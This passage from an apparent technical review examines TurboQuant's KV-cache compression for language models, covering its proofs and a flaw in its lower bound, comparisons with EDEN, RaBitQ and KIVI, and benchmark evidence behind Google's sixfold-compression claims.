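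D'Alberto simulated attention over artificial keys and measured how far compression shifted the attention weights, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of weights are identical. At 4 bits, with some extremely large coordinates, the divergence was 0.167 without QJL on the keys and 0.377 with it. According to the paper's abstract, QJL on keys was worse at every bit-width, but in the paper's table QJL did better at 2, 3, 5 and 7 bits. The QJL version also got worse from 2 to 3 bits, which shouldn't happen and may point to a fault in the simulation. I would be wary of relying on the 4-bit result alone.

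Nishida also states that QJL does harm at 3 bits or fewer, but bases this on the argument about the exponential and reports no test comparing results with and without the correction. Some evidence favors the correction. *TurboESM* (2026), which compresses the cache of a protein model, found that removing a sign correction lowered the cosine similarity between compressed and original results by 0.01 to 0.02. However, its sign bit was added to 3 bits instead of replacing one of them, and it recorded the sign of each coordinate's error without a random projection, so it isn't really QJL. *A JoLT for the KV cache* (2026) used the corrected version for keys and the MSE version for values, both at 4 bits. That combination still gave better perplexity than the paper's own method at about fourfold compression, so the correction doesn't necessarily ruin results at 4 bits.

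vLLM omits QJL from all its TurboQuant variants. Its documentation cites a consensus of at least five independent groups that the correction hurts attention by amplifying variance through softmax. vLLM's *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant* lists the bits for each variant, and the documentation explains how the software uses them:

| Variant | Keys | Values |
|---|---|---|
| k8v4 | FP8, no rotation | 4 bits, evenly spaced grid |
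| 4bit_nc | rotation, 16 centroids | 4 bits, evenly spaced grid |
| k3v4_nc | rotation, 8 centroids | 4 bits, evenly spaced grid |
| 3bit_nc | rotation, 8 centroids | 3 bits, evenly spaced grid |

The k8v4 variant thus uses neither stage of TurboQuant, despite its name. The letters "nc" stand for norm correction, the length correction mentioned earlier.

### One scale factor instead of one bit

Since the shrinkage is nearly the same for every vector, a server can remove it by making each decoded vector a little longer. EDEN already did this in 2022. After the same rotation and rounding as in TurboQuant's first stage, it multiplies the decoded vector by a scale factor $S$. Ben-Basat and colleagues, who developed EDEN, compared the two methods in their note of April 2026. For a rotated vector $y$ of length one and its rounded version $\tilde y$, EDEN offers two choices:

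$$S_{\text{unbiased}} = \frac{1}{\langle y,\tilde y\rangle}, \qquad S_{\text{least error}} = \frac{\langle y,\tilde y\rangle}{\lVert\tilde y\rVert^2}$$

The unbiased factor gives the decoded vector's component along the original exactly the right length. The remaining error is perpendicular to the original and averages out over random rotations. The least-error factor gives the multiple of $\tilde y$ closest to $y$. TurboQuant's MSE version uses $S=1$.

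At 1 bit, $\langle y,\tilde y\rangle$ is about 0.64, so the unbiased factor is about 1.57 and raises the average estimate from 0.32 back to 0.5. The factor can be applied without extra space, because the server already stores each vector's length and can multiply it by $S$ before storing it.

The unbiased factor is much more accurate than QJL. For a single unbiased bit per coordinate in high dimensions, Ben-Basat and colleagues give a squared error of 0.571 times the vector's squared length, compared with 1.57 for QJL. EDEN also uses all its bits for rounding. In their experiments, 2-bit EDEN estimated inner products more accurately than 3-bit TurboQuant with the correction, and 3-bit EDEN beat the 4-bit version. These results are consistent with the formulas. The variance of unbiased EDEN is about $D/(1-D)$ divided by $d$, or $0.13/d$ at 2 bits, while the TurboQuant paper gives $0.18/d$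 for its corrected version at 3 bits.

EDEN's squared error is only slightly lower than the MSE version's. With 128 coordinates, the least-error factor reduced the error by 0.13% at 1 bit, 0.68% at 2 bits, 1.48% at 3 bits and 2.25% at 4 bits. An additional bit reduces it by about 70%. The least-error factor is close to 1 because the centroids are averages, and it gets closer as the number of coordinates grows.

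vLLM's norm correction is another choice of $S$. It divides the decoded vector by its own length, so $S = 1/\lVert\tilde y\rVert$, which is the geometric mean of EDEN's two factors. This removes about half of the shrinkage. At 3 bits, inner products would be about 1.5% too small on average instead of 3%. Switching to EDEN's unbiased factor would remove the rest at no cost in memory, but at 4 bits only about half a percent is left to remove.

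EDEN's large advantage is therefore over a version of TurboQuant that vLLM and AMD don't use. The note's results come from synthetic vectors and text embeddings, so they don't show whether a better scale factor would noticeably change a language model's answers. Zandieh and colleagues don't appear to have replied publicly to the technical argument about scale factors.

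## What the proofs establish

The error figures in the last two sections, such as 11.7% at 2 bits, come from the TurboQuant paper's theory. Zandieh and colleagues state three theorems, which give an upper bound on the squared error of the MSE version, an upper bound on the inner-product error of the corrected version, and a lower bound on the error of every possible method. The claim that TurboQuant is within a factor of 2.7 of the optimum comes from comparing the first upper bound with the lower bound.

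### The three theorems

Take any vector $x$ of length one, compress it to $b$ bits per coordinate, and let $\tilde x$ be the decoded vector. For the MSE version, the first theorem gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\tilde x\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt3\,\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{4^b} \;\approx\; \frac{2.72}{4^b}$$

The bound is on an average over random rotations, so it holds for every input but not for every rotation a server might draw.

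The second theorem covers the corrected version. Its estimate of the inner product with a query $y$ is right on average, and

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\langle y,x\rangle-\langle y,\tilde x\rangle\big|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt3\,\pi^2\,\lVert y\rVert^2}{d}\cdot\frac{1}{4^b}$$

According to the third theorem, every method with the same number of bits has an expected squared error of at least $1/4^b$ on some input vector of length one. Its squared inner-product error is at least $1/(d\cdot 4^b)$ for some query vector of length one.

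Dividing the first ceiling by the floor gives the factor of 2.72. At low bit-widths the MSE version does better than that. The paper gives its errors at 3 and 4 bits to only one significant digit, as 0.03 and 0.009. Ann, Lee and Oh (2026), in *Block-Sphere Vector Quantization*, recomputed them as 0.0345 and 0.0095, which makes a visible difference to the comparison:

| Bits per coordinate | Ceiling from the theorem | Calculated error | Floor for any method | Error divided by floor | Gap in bits |
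|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.680 | 0.363 | 0.250 | 1.45 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.170 | 0.117 | 0.0625 | 1.87 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.0425 | 0.0345 | 0.0156 | 2.21 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 0.0095 | 0.0039 | 2.43 | 0.64 |

The last column converts the ratio into memory. Each additional bit cuts the error fourfold, so a factor of 2.72 corresponds to about 0.72 of a bit. A perfect method would need about 3.36 bits to match TurboQuant's error at 4 bits, which would make the cache 16% smaller. That leaves little room for improvement, at least for methods that don't adapt to the data. Using shorter codes for the more common centroids would recover about 0.2 of the 0.64-bit difference.

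The factor of 2.7 doesn't apply to the corrected version, whose ceiling for inner products is $\sqrt3\pi^2 \approx 17.1$ times the floor, a gap of about two bits. At 1 to 4 bits the paper gives squared errors of 1.57, 0.56, 0.18 and 0.047, each divided by $d$, which are 6 to 12 times the floor. The paper rounds 0.0345 to 0.03 before computing the last figure, which should be about 0.054, or 14 times the floor. Being unbiased doesn't require so large a gap, since Ann and colleagues prove that unbiased EDEN has a constant of 2.72 for inner products when the number of bits is large.

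### How the proofs work

The first proof reduces the problem to a single coordinate. Rotation preserves lengths, so the squared error of the vector equals the sum of the squared errors of its rotated coordinates. The rotated coordinates all follow the same distribution, so the expected total is $d$ times the expected squared error of one coordinate. This step doesn't need the near-independence of the coordinates, which the paper describes as crucial, because expected errors add whether or not the coordinates are independent. Independence affects how much a method could gain by rounding several coordinates together.

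What remains is the error of the best codebook with $2^b$ values. For more than 4 bits, Zandieh and colleagues use the Panter-Dite formula, a classic result about codebooks with many values. When the gaps between centroids are small, the distribution is almost flat within each gap, and rounding inside a gap of width $w$ causes an average squared error of $w^2/12$. The best codebook makes the gaps narrower where coordinates are common, with a density of centroids proportional to the cube root of the probability density $f$. Adding up the errors gives

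$$\frac{1}{12}\left(\int f(t)^{1/3}\,dt\right)^{3}\cdot\frac{1}{4^b}$$

For a normal distribution with variance $1/d$, this equals $\frac{\sqrt3\pi}{2d}\cdot\frac{1}{4^b}$, and multiplying by $d$ gives the theorem. The $4^b$ appears because each extra bit doubles the number of centroids, which halves the gaps between them and quarters the squared error.

The paper writes this as an upper bound, but strictly speaking it is an approximation that becomes exact as the number of bits grows. The paper also replaces the exact distribution of a coordinate with its normal limit. For 1 to 4 bits, the range people use in practice, it instead solves the codebook problem numerically, so the first theorem rests on a computation there rather than a proof. The computed values are clearly right, and they lie below the upper bound.

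Ben-Basat and colleagues point out that the one-bit method DRIVE already came with an exact result in 2021. With the least-error scale factor, its squared error is

$$\left(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\right)\left(1-\frac1d\right)$$

which is just under 0.363, while the general formula in the TurboQuant paper guarantees only 0.68 at 1 bit. They also say that the paper's figure of 0.36 is unproven and seems to come from observation. That is a little harsh, since the figure comes from solving an equation numerically, and at 1 bit anyone can check it by hand. Each half of a normal distribution with variance 1 averages ±0.798, and $1-0.798^2$ is 0.363.

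The second proof treats the two stages separately. With the first stage's codes and residual $r$ fixed, each of the $d$ signs gives an independent, unbiased estimate of the residual's inner product with the query, with a variance of at most $\frac{\pi}{2}\lVert r\rVert^2\lVert y\rVert^2$. Averaging the $d$ estimates divides this bound by $d$. The expected value of $\lVert r\rVert^2$ is the MSE version's error at $b-1$ bits, which the first theorem bounds. The constant of 17.1 is therefore the product of 2.72 from the first theorem, 4 for using one fewer bit in the first stage, and 1.57 for the noise in the signs.

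The lower bound on error must hold for every method, including those that use random numbers. Yao's minimax principle reduces the problem to fixed methods. A randomized method is a random choice among fixed methods, so if every fixed method has an average error of at least $1/4^b$ on randomly drawn inputs, every randomized method does too. Each method must therefore have an error at least that large, on average, for some input. Zandieh and colleagues draw the inputs uniformly from the sphere and apply a lower bound that follows from Claude Shannon's work on lossy compression.

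Shannon's argument is roughly as follows. With $bd$ bits, a method can produce at most $2^{bd}$ different decoded vectors. If each one represents the inputs within a distance $r$ of it, it covers roughly a share $r^d$ of the space. Together they can cover the whole space only if $2^{bd}\cdot r^d$ is at least 1, so $r^2$ must be at least about $1/4^b$. The result for inner products follows because a vector's squared error is the sum of its squared errors along $d$ perpendicular directions, so at least one direction has at least $1/d$ of the total.

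### A mistake in the floor

Ann and colleagues found an error in this proof. Shannon's bound depends on the entropy of the inputs, which measures how much volume they fill. The inputs here lie on the surface of a sphere, which has no volume, so their entropy isn't finite. The TurboQuant paper uses the surface area in place of the volume.

As stated, the third theorem is false for very short vectors. With two coordinates and 2 bits for each, a method has 4 bits in total, enough to distinguish 16 evenly spaced points on the unit circle. Every point on the circle is within 0.2 of the nearest of these, so the squared error never exceeds 0.04. Under the theorem, some input must have an expected squared error of at least 0.0625.

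To repair the proof, Ann and colleagues apply Shannon's bound to the first $d-1$ coordinates, which determine the last one except for its sign. The corrected floor is

$$c_d\left(\frac14\right)^{\frac{bd}{d-1}}$$

where $c_d$ is 0.936 for 100 coordinates and 0.991 for 1,000. The bits of $d$ coordinates in effect describe only $d-1$ dimensions. With 100 coordinates, the floor drops by about 8% at 1 bit and 12% at 4 bits. For vectors as short as keys, TurboQuant is therefore slightly further from the optimum than the table suggests, but the paper's overall conclusion survives.

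### How much of the gap a better method can close

The same paper proposes BlockQuant, a method that closes part of the gap. It rotates vectors in the same way but then rounds small blocks of coordinates together. With 2 bits per coordinate, a pair of coordinates has 16 possible codes. TurboQuant's codes form a 4 × 4 grid. About 11% of pairs fall into each of the four central cells but under 3% into each corner, because two large coordinates rarely occur together. BlockQuant places its 16 points wherever they reduce the error most.

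Ann and colleagues prove that, for large bit-widths, this lowers the constant from 2.72 to 2.02 with blocks of two coordinates and to 1.77 with blocks of three. At 4 bits, blocks of three reduce the error from 0.0095 to 0.0071, about as much as adding a fifth of a bit would. At 1 bit, the error barely falls, from 0.363 to 0.357. In their test on 100,000 text embeddings, BlockQuant had lower squared errors than TurboQuant, EDEN and RaBitQ, another method based on rotation.

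Coding coordinates in blocks makes the search more complicated. At 4 bits per coordinate, a block of three has 4,096 possible codes, whereas TurboQuant compares each coordinate with 16 centroids. Ann and colleagues avoid checking all 4,096 by preparing short lists of candidates for each region. A single block covering the whole vector would bring the error close to the corrected floor, which shows that the floor is nearly as high as it could be. But nobody can build that version for a 128-coordinate key, because at 2 bits per coordinate it would need a codebook with $2^{256}$ entries.

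### From single vectors to real caches

None of the theorems is about language models. They limit the error of one vector relative to its length, whereas softmax weights depend on the absolute error in a score. Suppose a key and a query each have length 5. Based on the paper's figure for the corrected version at 3 bits, the typical error in their score is about 0.08 after the usual division by $\sqrt{128}$. If both have length 20, the relative bound is the same, but the typical error is about 1.3, enough to multiply or divide the token's weight relative to the others by almost four.

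The theorems also don't establish how errors build up from layer to layer, or how large they can get before an answer changes. In Nishida's 3-bit tests, compression hardly affected Llama-3.1-8B but badly damaged Qwen2.5-3B, although the formulas give the same relative error for both. (Nishida used a Hadamard transform, which the theorems don't cover.) The paper's claim of "quality neutrality" at 3.5 bits comes from its experiments, not its proofs.

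The floor also applies only to methods that must handle any vector, so it is not a limit on compressing real caches. If all of a model's keys were nonzero in only the same 32 of their 128 coordinates, a method designed for such keys could divide 256 bits among those 32, with 8 bits for each. Its squared error would be below 0.0001, while the floor for the same budget, 2 bits per coordinate, is 0.0625.

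Real keys have patterns, but the rotation prevents TurboQuant from using them. It makes every vector look like a random point on the sphere, which is the hardest kind of input to compress, so every key does no better or worse than a random vector. Google's tests on language models depart from this design by giving outlier channels extra bits, a simple way of using structure in the data that the theorems don't cover. Methods that calibrate on sample text, such as KVQuant, use more of this structure, and the proven lower bound on error doesn't limit what they can gain on the kind of data they were fitted to.

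### Average errors and rare large ones

A limit on the average squared error does not determine how often very large errors occur. This could matter in long conversations. At its full context, Llama-3.1-8B computes 131,072 attention scores in each of 32 query heads in each of 32 layers, or about 134 million for every new token. An error with a one-in-a-million chance per score would occur, on average, more than a hundred times per token.

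The developers of RaBitQ make this the centre of their theoretical objection. RaBitQ is a vector quantization method from 2024 that also starts with a random rotation but rounds to an evenly spaced grid. Its guarantee has a different form: for vectors of length one, the error in an inner product is at most $\varepsilon$, except with probability $\delta$. In 2017, the mathematicians Noga Alon and Bo'az Klartag worked out how many bits per coordinate such a guarantee requires:

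$$b = \Theta\!\left(\log\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{d\,\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor", and the formula applies when $d$ lies between $\log(1/\delta)$ and $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. The failure probability appears inside two logarithms, so making failures much rarer takes very little extra space. Gao, Gou and colleagues (2025) proved that RaBitQ achieves this optimum.

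Gao, Gou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting RaBitQ and TurboQuant*, argue that TurboQuant's stated guarantee doesn't achieve a bit count that grows only with $\log\log(1/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of a large error. The second theorem limits only the variance $\sigma^2$ of the error. The standard way to get from a variance to a probability is Chebyshev's inequality, by which an error of at least $\varepsilon$ has a probability of at most $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$. Each extra bit lowers this bound only fourfold, so the number of bits grows with $\log(1/\delta)$, which Gao and colleagues call exponentially worse.

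For 128 coordinates and a permitted error of 0.1, the second theorem and Chebyshev's inequality together guarantee a failure rate of at most one in a thousand with 6.9 bits per coordinate, and at most one in a million with 11.8 bits. If the errors followed a bell curve with the same variance, 3.6 and 4.2 bits would be enough.

Gao and colleagues are right about what the theorem implies, but the guarantee may be weak only because nobody has done a finer analysis yet. It rests on Chebyshev's inequality, which has to hold for every distribution with a given variance, including very odd ones. TurboQuant's error is the sum of many small contributions, and the distribution of such a sum is usually close to a bell curve.

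Google's authors have addressed only RaBitQ's side of the comparison. Their paper had called RaBitQ's guarantees suboptimal. According to Machine Heart's *TurboQuant’s Alleged Misconduct*, the second author, Majid Daliri, replied on OpenReview that RaBitQ's main theorem contains a hidden constant that seemed to allow far larger errors. Daliri accepted that the proof in the RaBitQ paper's appendix gives a strict bound, and said the team would correct their own paper. Gao, in *TurboQuant and RaBitQ*, reports that Zandieh was willing to make this correction only after the ICLR conference. None of the four points in Daliri's reply, as Machine Heart lists them, deals with large errors in TurboQuant.

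Ann and colleagues supplied the missing analysis in May 2026 by combining separate probability bounds for the first stage and for QJL, rather than starting from the variance. They proved that the corrected version of TurboQuant and unbiased EDEN both reach the Alon-Klartag optimum as long as $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\frac1\delta$ is at most roughly $d$. In the example, that expression is 69 for a failure probability of one in a thousand and 138 for one in a million, so keys with 128 coordinates are near the edge of the proven range. RaBitQ's guarantee has no such restriction, so it also covers the high-accuracy cases.

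These results ignore constant factors, so they can't show which method is more accurate at 3 or 4 bits. The average errors that Ann and colleagues calculated are more useful for that, and they show that the more accurate method depends on the measure. At 4 bits, TurboQuant's MSE version reconstructs vectors slightly better than RaBitQ, with a squared error of 0.0095 against 0.0115. For unbiased inner products, RaBitQ's squared error is about a quarter of that of TurboQuant's corrected version.

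## Google's own tests of accuracy and memory

Zandieh and colleagues tested the accuracy of language models with a compressed KV cache in two experiments. In one, a model had to find a sentence hidden in a long text. The other was a mix of reading and writing tasks. The results support compression of about 4.5 times with no measurable loss of accuracy, or about six times with a small loss. Google promised sixfold compression with perfect accuracy in its blog post.

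### A sentence hidden in a long text

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the tester plants an unrelated sentence in a long text and asks the model about it. Zandieh and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct texts of 4,000 to 104,000 tokens and scored how accurately it retrieved the sentence. Each compression method had to shrink the cache to a quarter of its usual size.

Two of the rivals, SnapKV and PyramidKV, save memory by discarding tokens. Khalaf, Shamshoum and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorKV*, a paper on another compression method, explain that SnapKV looks at which tokens the end of the prompt pays attention to and keeps those. PyramidKV also lets the number of tokens it keeps vary from layer to layer. KIVI, PolarQuant and TurboQuant keep every token but use fewer bits for each. Papernotes, a site that summarizes conference papers, lists these scores:

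| Method | Retrieval score |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 0.997 |
| TurboQuant | 0.997 |
| PolarQuant | 0.995 |
| KIVI | 0.981 |
| PyramidKV | 0.895 |
| SnapKV | 0.858 |

The test clearly separates methods that keep all tokens from methods that don't, because if SnapKV throws away the needle, no later step can bring it back. The three quantization methods are harder to tell apart, since they all score within 0.016 of the uncompressed model. The needle is a sentence about sandwiches that stands out from the surrounding text, so the model can probably find it even when the attention scores are somewhat wrong. Khalaf and colleagues used a 64-digit number as the needle in their test because every method they compared did almost perfectly with shorter numbers.

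They also ran the same Llama model on RULER, a set of 13 synthetic tasks that includes harder needle tests, with TurboQuant at 3.5 bits. On the simplest needle task it scored 100 at every length. On the hardest, the haystack itself consists of similar needles, each with a long random identifier, and the model has to pick out the right one. There the scores fell sharply:

| Context length | Hardest needle task, uncompressed | Hardest needle task, TurboQuant | Average of 13 tasks, uncompressed | Average of 13 tasks, TurboQuant |
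|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | 99 | 89 | 88.3 | 85.7 |
| 64K | 97 | 64 | 86.4 | 81.8 |
| 96K | 95 | 32 | 84.1 | 76.1 |

A competitor ran this test, and its version of TurboQuant may differ from Google's. That version seems to work, since it stayed within two points of the uncompressed model on five question-answering tasks from LongBench, the benchmark Google used for its other experiment. The more likely explanation for the result is that picking one identifier out of thousands of similar ones requires more precise scores than finding an odd sentence.

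In the blog post, Zandieh and Mirrokni say Google tested its methods on RULER and other benchmarks, and they report "perfect downstream results across all benchmarks" in needle tests. The TurboQuant paper contains no RULER results.

### What LongBench measures

LongBench is a collection of tasks with long inputs. Zandieh and colleagues used LongBench-E, a subset in which the lengths are more evenly spread. It has 13 tasks of six types:

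- Single-document questions ask about one text, such as a research paper.
- Multi-document questions require the model to combine facts from several passages.
- For summarization, the model condenses government reports or sets of news articles.
- Few-shot tasks show the model some solved examples and then a new case of the same kind.
- The two synthetic tasks are to count the distinct paragraphs in a text and to find the paragraph that matches a summary.
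- Code tasks ask for the next line of a program.

Each task has a score from 0 to 100. For questions, the score mostly measures how many words the answer shares with a reference answer. For summaries, it measures overlap with a reference summary, so good summaries that use different words get low scores.

Some of these tasks would hardly show damage from compression. When Khalaf and colleagues ran the uncompressed Llama model on the full LongBench, it scored 10.9 at counting paragraphs and 100 at finding the matching one. Compression can't make the model much worse at counting, and it would have to do considerable harm before the model missed a whole paragraph. The texts are also fairly short. *PatternKV* (2025) lists average lengths of about 4,900 to 11,200 words for the three multi-document tasks in the full LongBench, a small part of what Llama-3.1-8B can read at once.

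### How KIVI works

KIVI, the main rival in this experiment, fits an evenly spaced grid to each group of numbers, as ordinary methods do. For a group $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and $b$ bits, it computes

$$z=\min_i x_i,\qquad s=\frac{\max_i x_i-z}{2^b-1},\qquad \mathrm{code}_i=\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x_i-z}{s}\right)$$

and decodes each number as $z+s\cdot\mathrm{code}_i$. Suppose the numbers in a group range from −1 to 5 and KIVI has 2 bits for each. Then $z=-1$ and $s=2$, so the allowed values are −1, 1, 3 and 5, and a coordinate of 1.6 becomes 1. Engineers call this asymmetric quantization because the grid doesn't have to be centered on zero.

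KIVI groups keys by coordinate across many tokens. Values don't have the consistently large coordinates that keys do, so KIVI groups them within each token. It holds new keys in a 16-bit buffer until there are enough to fill a group, then compresses them and clears them from the buffer.

Zandieh and colleagues list KIVI at 3 and 5 bits per number. These are probably its 2-bit and 4-bit versions, plus 1 bit per number for the scale and zero point stored with each group of 32 numbers. Larger groups would add less. *KVLinC* (2025), a paper on a rival method, puts 2-bit KIVI at 2.46 bits per number including this overhead, about the same as TurboQuant's smallest setting. Google's comparison therefore doesn't show how KIVI would have done with the same amount of memory as TurboQuant.

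### The LongBench scores

Here are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from the first version of the TurboQuant paper. The average counts each of the 13 tasks equally, so few-shot learning, which has three tasks, gets slightly more weight than the other task types.

| Task type | Uncompressed | TurboQuant, 3.5 bits | TurboQuant, 2.5 bits | PolarQuant, 3.9 bits | KIVI, 5 bits | KIVI, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
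| Single-document questions | 45.29 | 45.01 | 44.16 | 45.18 | 45.04 | 43.38 |
| Multi-document questions | 45.16 | 45.31 | 44.96 | 44.48 | 45.70 | 37.99 |
| Summarization | 26.55 | 26.00 | 24.80 | 26.23 | 26.47 | 27.16 |
| Few-shot | 68.38 | 68.63 | 68.01 | 68.25 | 68.57 | 68.38 |
| Synthetic | 59.54 | 59.95 | 59.65 | 60.07 | 59.55 | 59.50 |
| Code | 46.28 | 46.17 | 45.76 | 45.24 | 46.41 | 44.68 |
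| Average | 50.06 | 50.06 | 49.44 | 49.78 | 50.16 | 48.50 |

The phrase "absolute quality neutrality" comes from the two averages of 50.06, but the exact tie is a coincidence. At 3.5 bits the model scored 0.55 points lower on summarization and 0.41 higher on the synthetic tasks, and the gains and losses canceled out. KIVI at 5 bits beat the uncompressed model by 0.10, although rounding the cache presumably doesn't improve the model. Differences of a few tenths are best treated as noise, and by that standard LongBench detected no loss at 3.5 bits.

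At 2.5 bits the average fell by 0.62 points, or 1.2%. On the second model, which Zandieh and colleagues call Ministral-7B-Instruct, it fell from 49.89 to 49.62. Mistral AI has a Mistral 7B and a Ministral 8B, so it isn't clear which model they meant. They tested no other compression method on this model, though they write that TurboQuant outperforms other methods on both. On Llama, KIVI at 5 bits scored higher than TurboQuant at either setting, but it used much more memory.

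TurboQuant's lead over 3-bit KIVI comes entirely from multi-document questions, where KIVI lost seven points. Without those two tasks, KIVI would have averaged 50.4 and TurboQuant at 2.5 bits 50.3. The loss may be real, but it doesn't seem typical of KIVI. In *KVLinC*'s tests, Llama-3.2-3B did slightly better with 2-bit KIVI than without compression on all three multi-document tasks. The model's average over 14 tasks fell from 40.4 to 39.4.

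The conference version of the paper has different results for the 2.5-bit setting. According to Papernotes, its average on Llama is 49.74 instead of 49.44. Summarization rose from 24.80 to 26.75, which is higher than the uncompressed score, and multi-document questions fell from 44.96 to 44.01. The uncompressed and 3.5-bit results did not change. The new numbers could come from another random rotation or from changed settings. Because the summarization score moved by almost two points between two versions of the same experiment, I wouldn't read much into which tasks show small losses. Neither table includes a range of scores over repeated runs with different rotations.

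Papernotes' table also lacks the 5-bit KIVI row, though the summary's writer may have left it out. The paper's abstract still describes 3.5 bits as neutral in quality and 2.5 bits as marginally worse.

### Where the sixfold figure comes from

In the paper, Zandieh and colleagues report 4× compression for the needle test and at least 4.5× for LongBench, but in the introduction they say that TurboQuant does well on both while compressing the cache more than 5×. The later blog post gives the needle-test figure as "at least 6x" and includes a separate claim that 3 bits are enough to avoid any loss of accuracy.

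Dividing the usual 16 bits by the new number of bits gives compression ratios of 6.4 for 2.5 bits, 5.3 for 3 bits and 4.6 for 3.5 bits. A sixfold saving requires 2.67 bits or fewer, so the 3-bit cache in the blog post is too large. Of the settings in the paper's LongBench table, only 2.5 bits is small enough, and it has the "marginal" loss. The paper has no LongBench result at 3 bits.

The server also has to store each vector's length, which adds an eighth of a bit per number. Compressing the outlier channels separately, as Zandieh and colleagues did for LongBench, would require two lengths. If they also used the one-bit correction, each group would need a residual length as well. The compression ratios then come out as follows:

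| Bits per number for the codes | Codes only | One length | Two lengths | Two lengths and two residual lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| 3.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

The 2.5-bit figure might already include the lengths, since the split described in the paper averages only 2.25 bits. If so, a compression ratio of 6.4 would be correct for a version that stores two lengths and omits the correction. For the 3.5-bit setting, Khalaf and colleagues list ratios of 4.5 in their RULER tests and 4.2 on LongBench, in line with the bottom row.

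On LongBench, TurboQuant showed no measured loss at 4 to 4.6 times compression and a slight loss at 5.3 to 6.4 times. At the setting with no measured loss, Llama-3.1-8B's 16 GiB cache would shrink to between 3.5 and 4 GiB, whereas the blog post implies 2.7 GiB or less. Google may have gotten a perfect result on a needle test at sixfold compression, since that test is easy, but the paper reports it only at fourfold.

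In their blog post, Zandieh and Mirrokni say that Google used Gemma and Mistral for its tests, but their LongBench chart shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the paper has no results for Gemma.

### Short answers

Most LongBench answers are a few words or a line of code, and the longest are summaries. haowang94 (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the TurboQuant Buzz on Social Media*, calls such tasks relatively easy for a compressed cache because the model still reads the prompt with an uncompressed one. During prefill, it computes the keys and values of the whole prompt and uses them at full precision. Only the tokens of the answer depend on the compressed versions, so short answers test the compression less.

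Compression errors are a bigger problem for a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning. The model computes each new token's keys and values from attention over a compressed cache, so they carry some of the cache's errors, and the server then adds more by rounding them. Later tokens depend on these keys and values. The critic, who works on information theory and has tried to add another compression method to vLLM, concludes that TurboQuant's performance on reasoning, coding and agent tasks was still unknown in March 2026. The objection was reasonable because the longest outputs in Google's tests were summaries.

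Zandieh and colleagues made their test stricter in one respect by compressing the tokens of the answer as well as the prompt. They say that KIVI and PolarQuant leave generated tokens uncompressed, but this is not quite true of KIVI, which compresses them once it has enough to fill a group. With *PatternKV*'s settings, that takes 128 tokens, so KIVI would compress most of a long answer. Compressing the answer can't have mattered much for most tasks, because a 20-token answer to a 10,000-token prompt adds only 0.2% to the cache.

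### The choice of models and rivals

Both models were small, and Llama 3.1 was nine months old when the paper appeared and 20 months old by the time of the blog post. Results on one small model don't transfer reliably to another. In *KVLinC*'s tests of 2-bit KIVI, Qwen2.5-3B lost 3.4 points on average while Llama-3.2-3B lost one, and Qwen's score for finding a matching paragraph fell from 42.8 to 31.2. The difference between a Llama and a Qwen model was even larger in Nishida's 3-bit tests, mentioned earlier. Google may have picked a model that tolerates compression well. It also tested only models with conventional attention, whereas many newer open models already have much smaller caches.

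Google also compared TurboQuant with a narrow set of methods. KIVI, SnapKV and PyramidKV all date from the first half of 2024, and PolarQuant shares some authors with TurboQuant. Zandieh and colleagues cite KVQuant and QuaRot, a 2024 method that also rotates vectors before rounding them, but they tested neither on the cache. They also left out AQUA-KV, which *Cache Me If You Must* (2025) had introduced three months before their paper. Its developers had tested it on LongBench at 2, 3 and 4 bits, with Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters and Qwen models of 3 and 7 billion. The results show that TurboQuant beat 3-bit KIVI, a well-known method, but not that it was the best method available in April 2025.

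Google hadn't released any code, so other researchers couldn't easily fill these gaps. *OScaR* and *KVarN*, two papers on rival methods from May and June 2026, both give this as the reason they used community versions of TurboQuant. These versions can differ from what Google describes. For example, the vLLM version used in *KVarN* doesn't compress the first and last two layers.

The last problem is that Google measured both accuracy and memory against a 16-bit cache, although servers could already store the cache in FP8, which halves its size. vLLM's study of TurboQuant uses FP8 as its baseline. Compared with an FP8 cache, TurboQuant shrinks the cache by a factor of 2 to 2.3 at 3.5 bits and 2.7 to 3.2 at 2.5 bits. In FP8, the Llama cache in the example takes up 8 GiB rather than 16, and the 3.5-bit setting, which had no measured loss, would save another 4 to 4.5 GiB.

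## Independent tests of accuracy

Other researchers have run TurboQuant on larger models and harder tasks than Google did. They mostly found small losses in accuracy at 3.5 to 4 bits. At 3 bits, where Google had promised no loss in its blog post, models did much worse on very long texts and difficult reasoning. During 2026, developers of several newer methods reported better accuracy with smaller caches.

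### Red Hat's tests on larger models

The most thorough independent test was vLLM's study of May 2026, run by Eldar Kurtić, Michael Goin and Alexandre Marques of the software company Red Hat. They compared vLLM's four TurboQuant variants with BF16 and FP8 on four open models, ranging from 30 billion to more than 200 billion parameters.

Their retrieval test was OpenAI's MRCR. The model reads a long conversation in which the user makes several nearly identical requests, such as for poems on the same subject, and then has to reproduce the answer to one of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, read texts of up to 256,000 tokens. Its scores, averaged over all text lengths, were:

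| Cache | Bits for keys | Bits for values | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 16 | 45.8 |
| FP8 | 8 | 8 | 43.1 |
| k8v4 | 8 | 4 | 43.0 |
| 4bit_nc | 4 | 4 | 42.3 |
| k3v4_nc | 3 | 4 | 33.5 |
| 3bit_nc | 3 | 3 | 31.2 |

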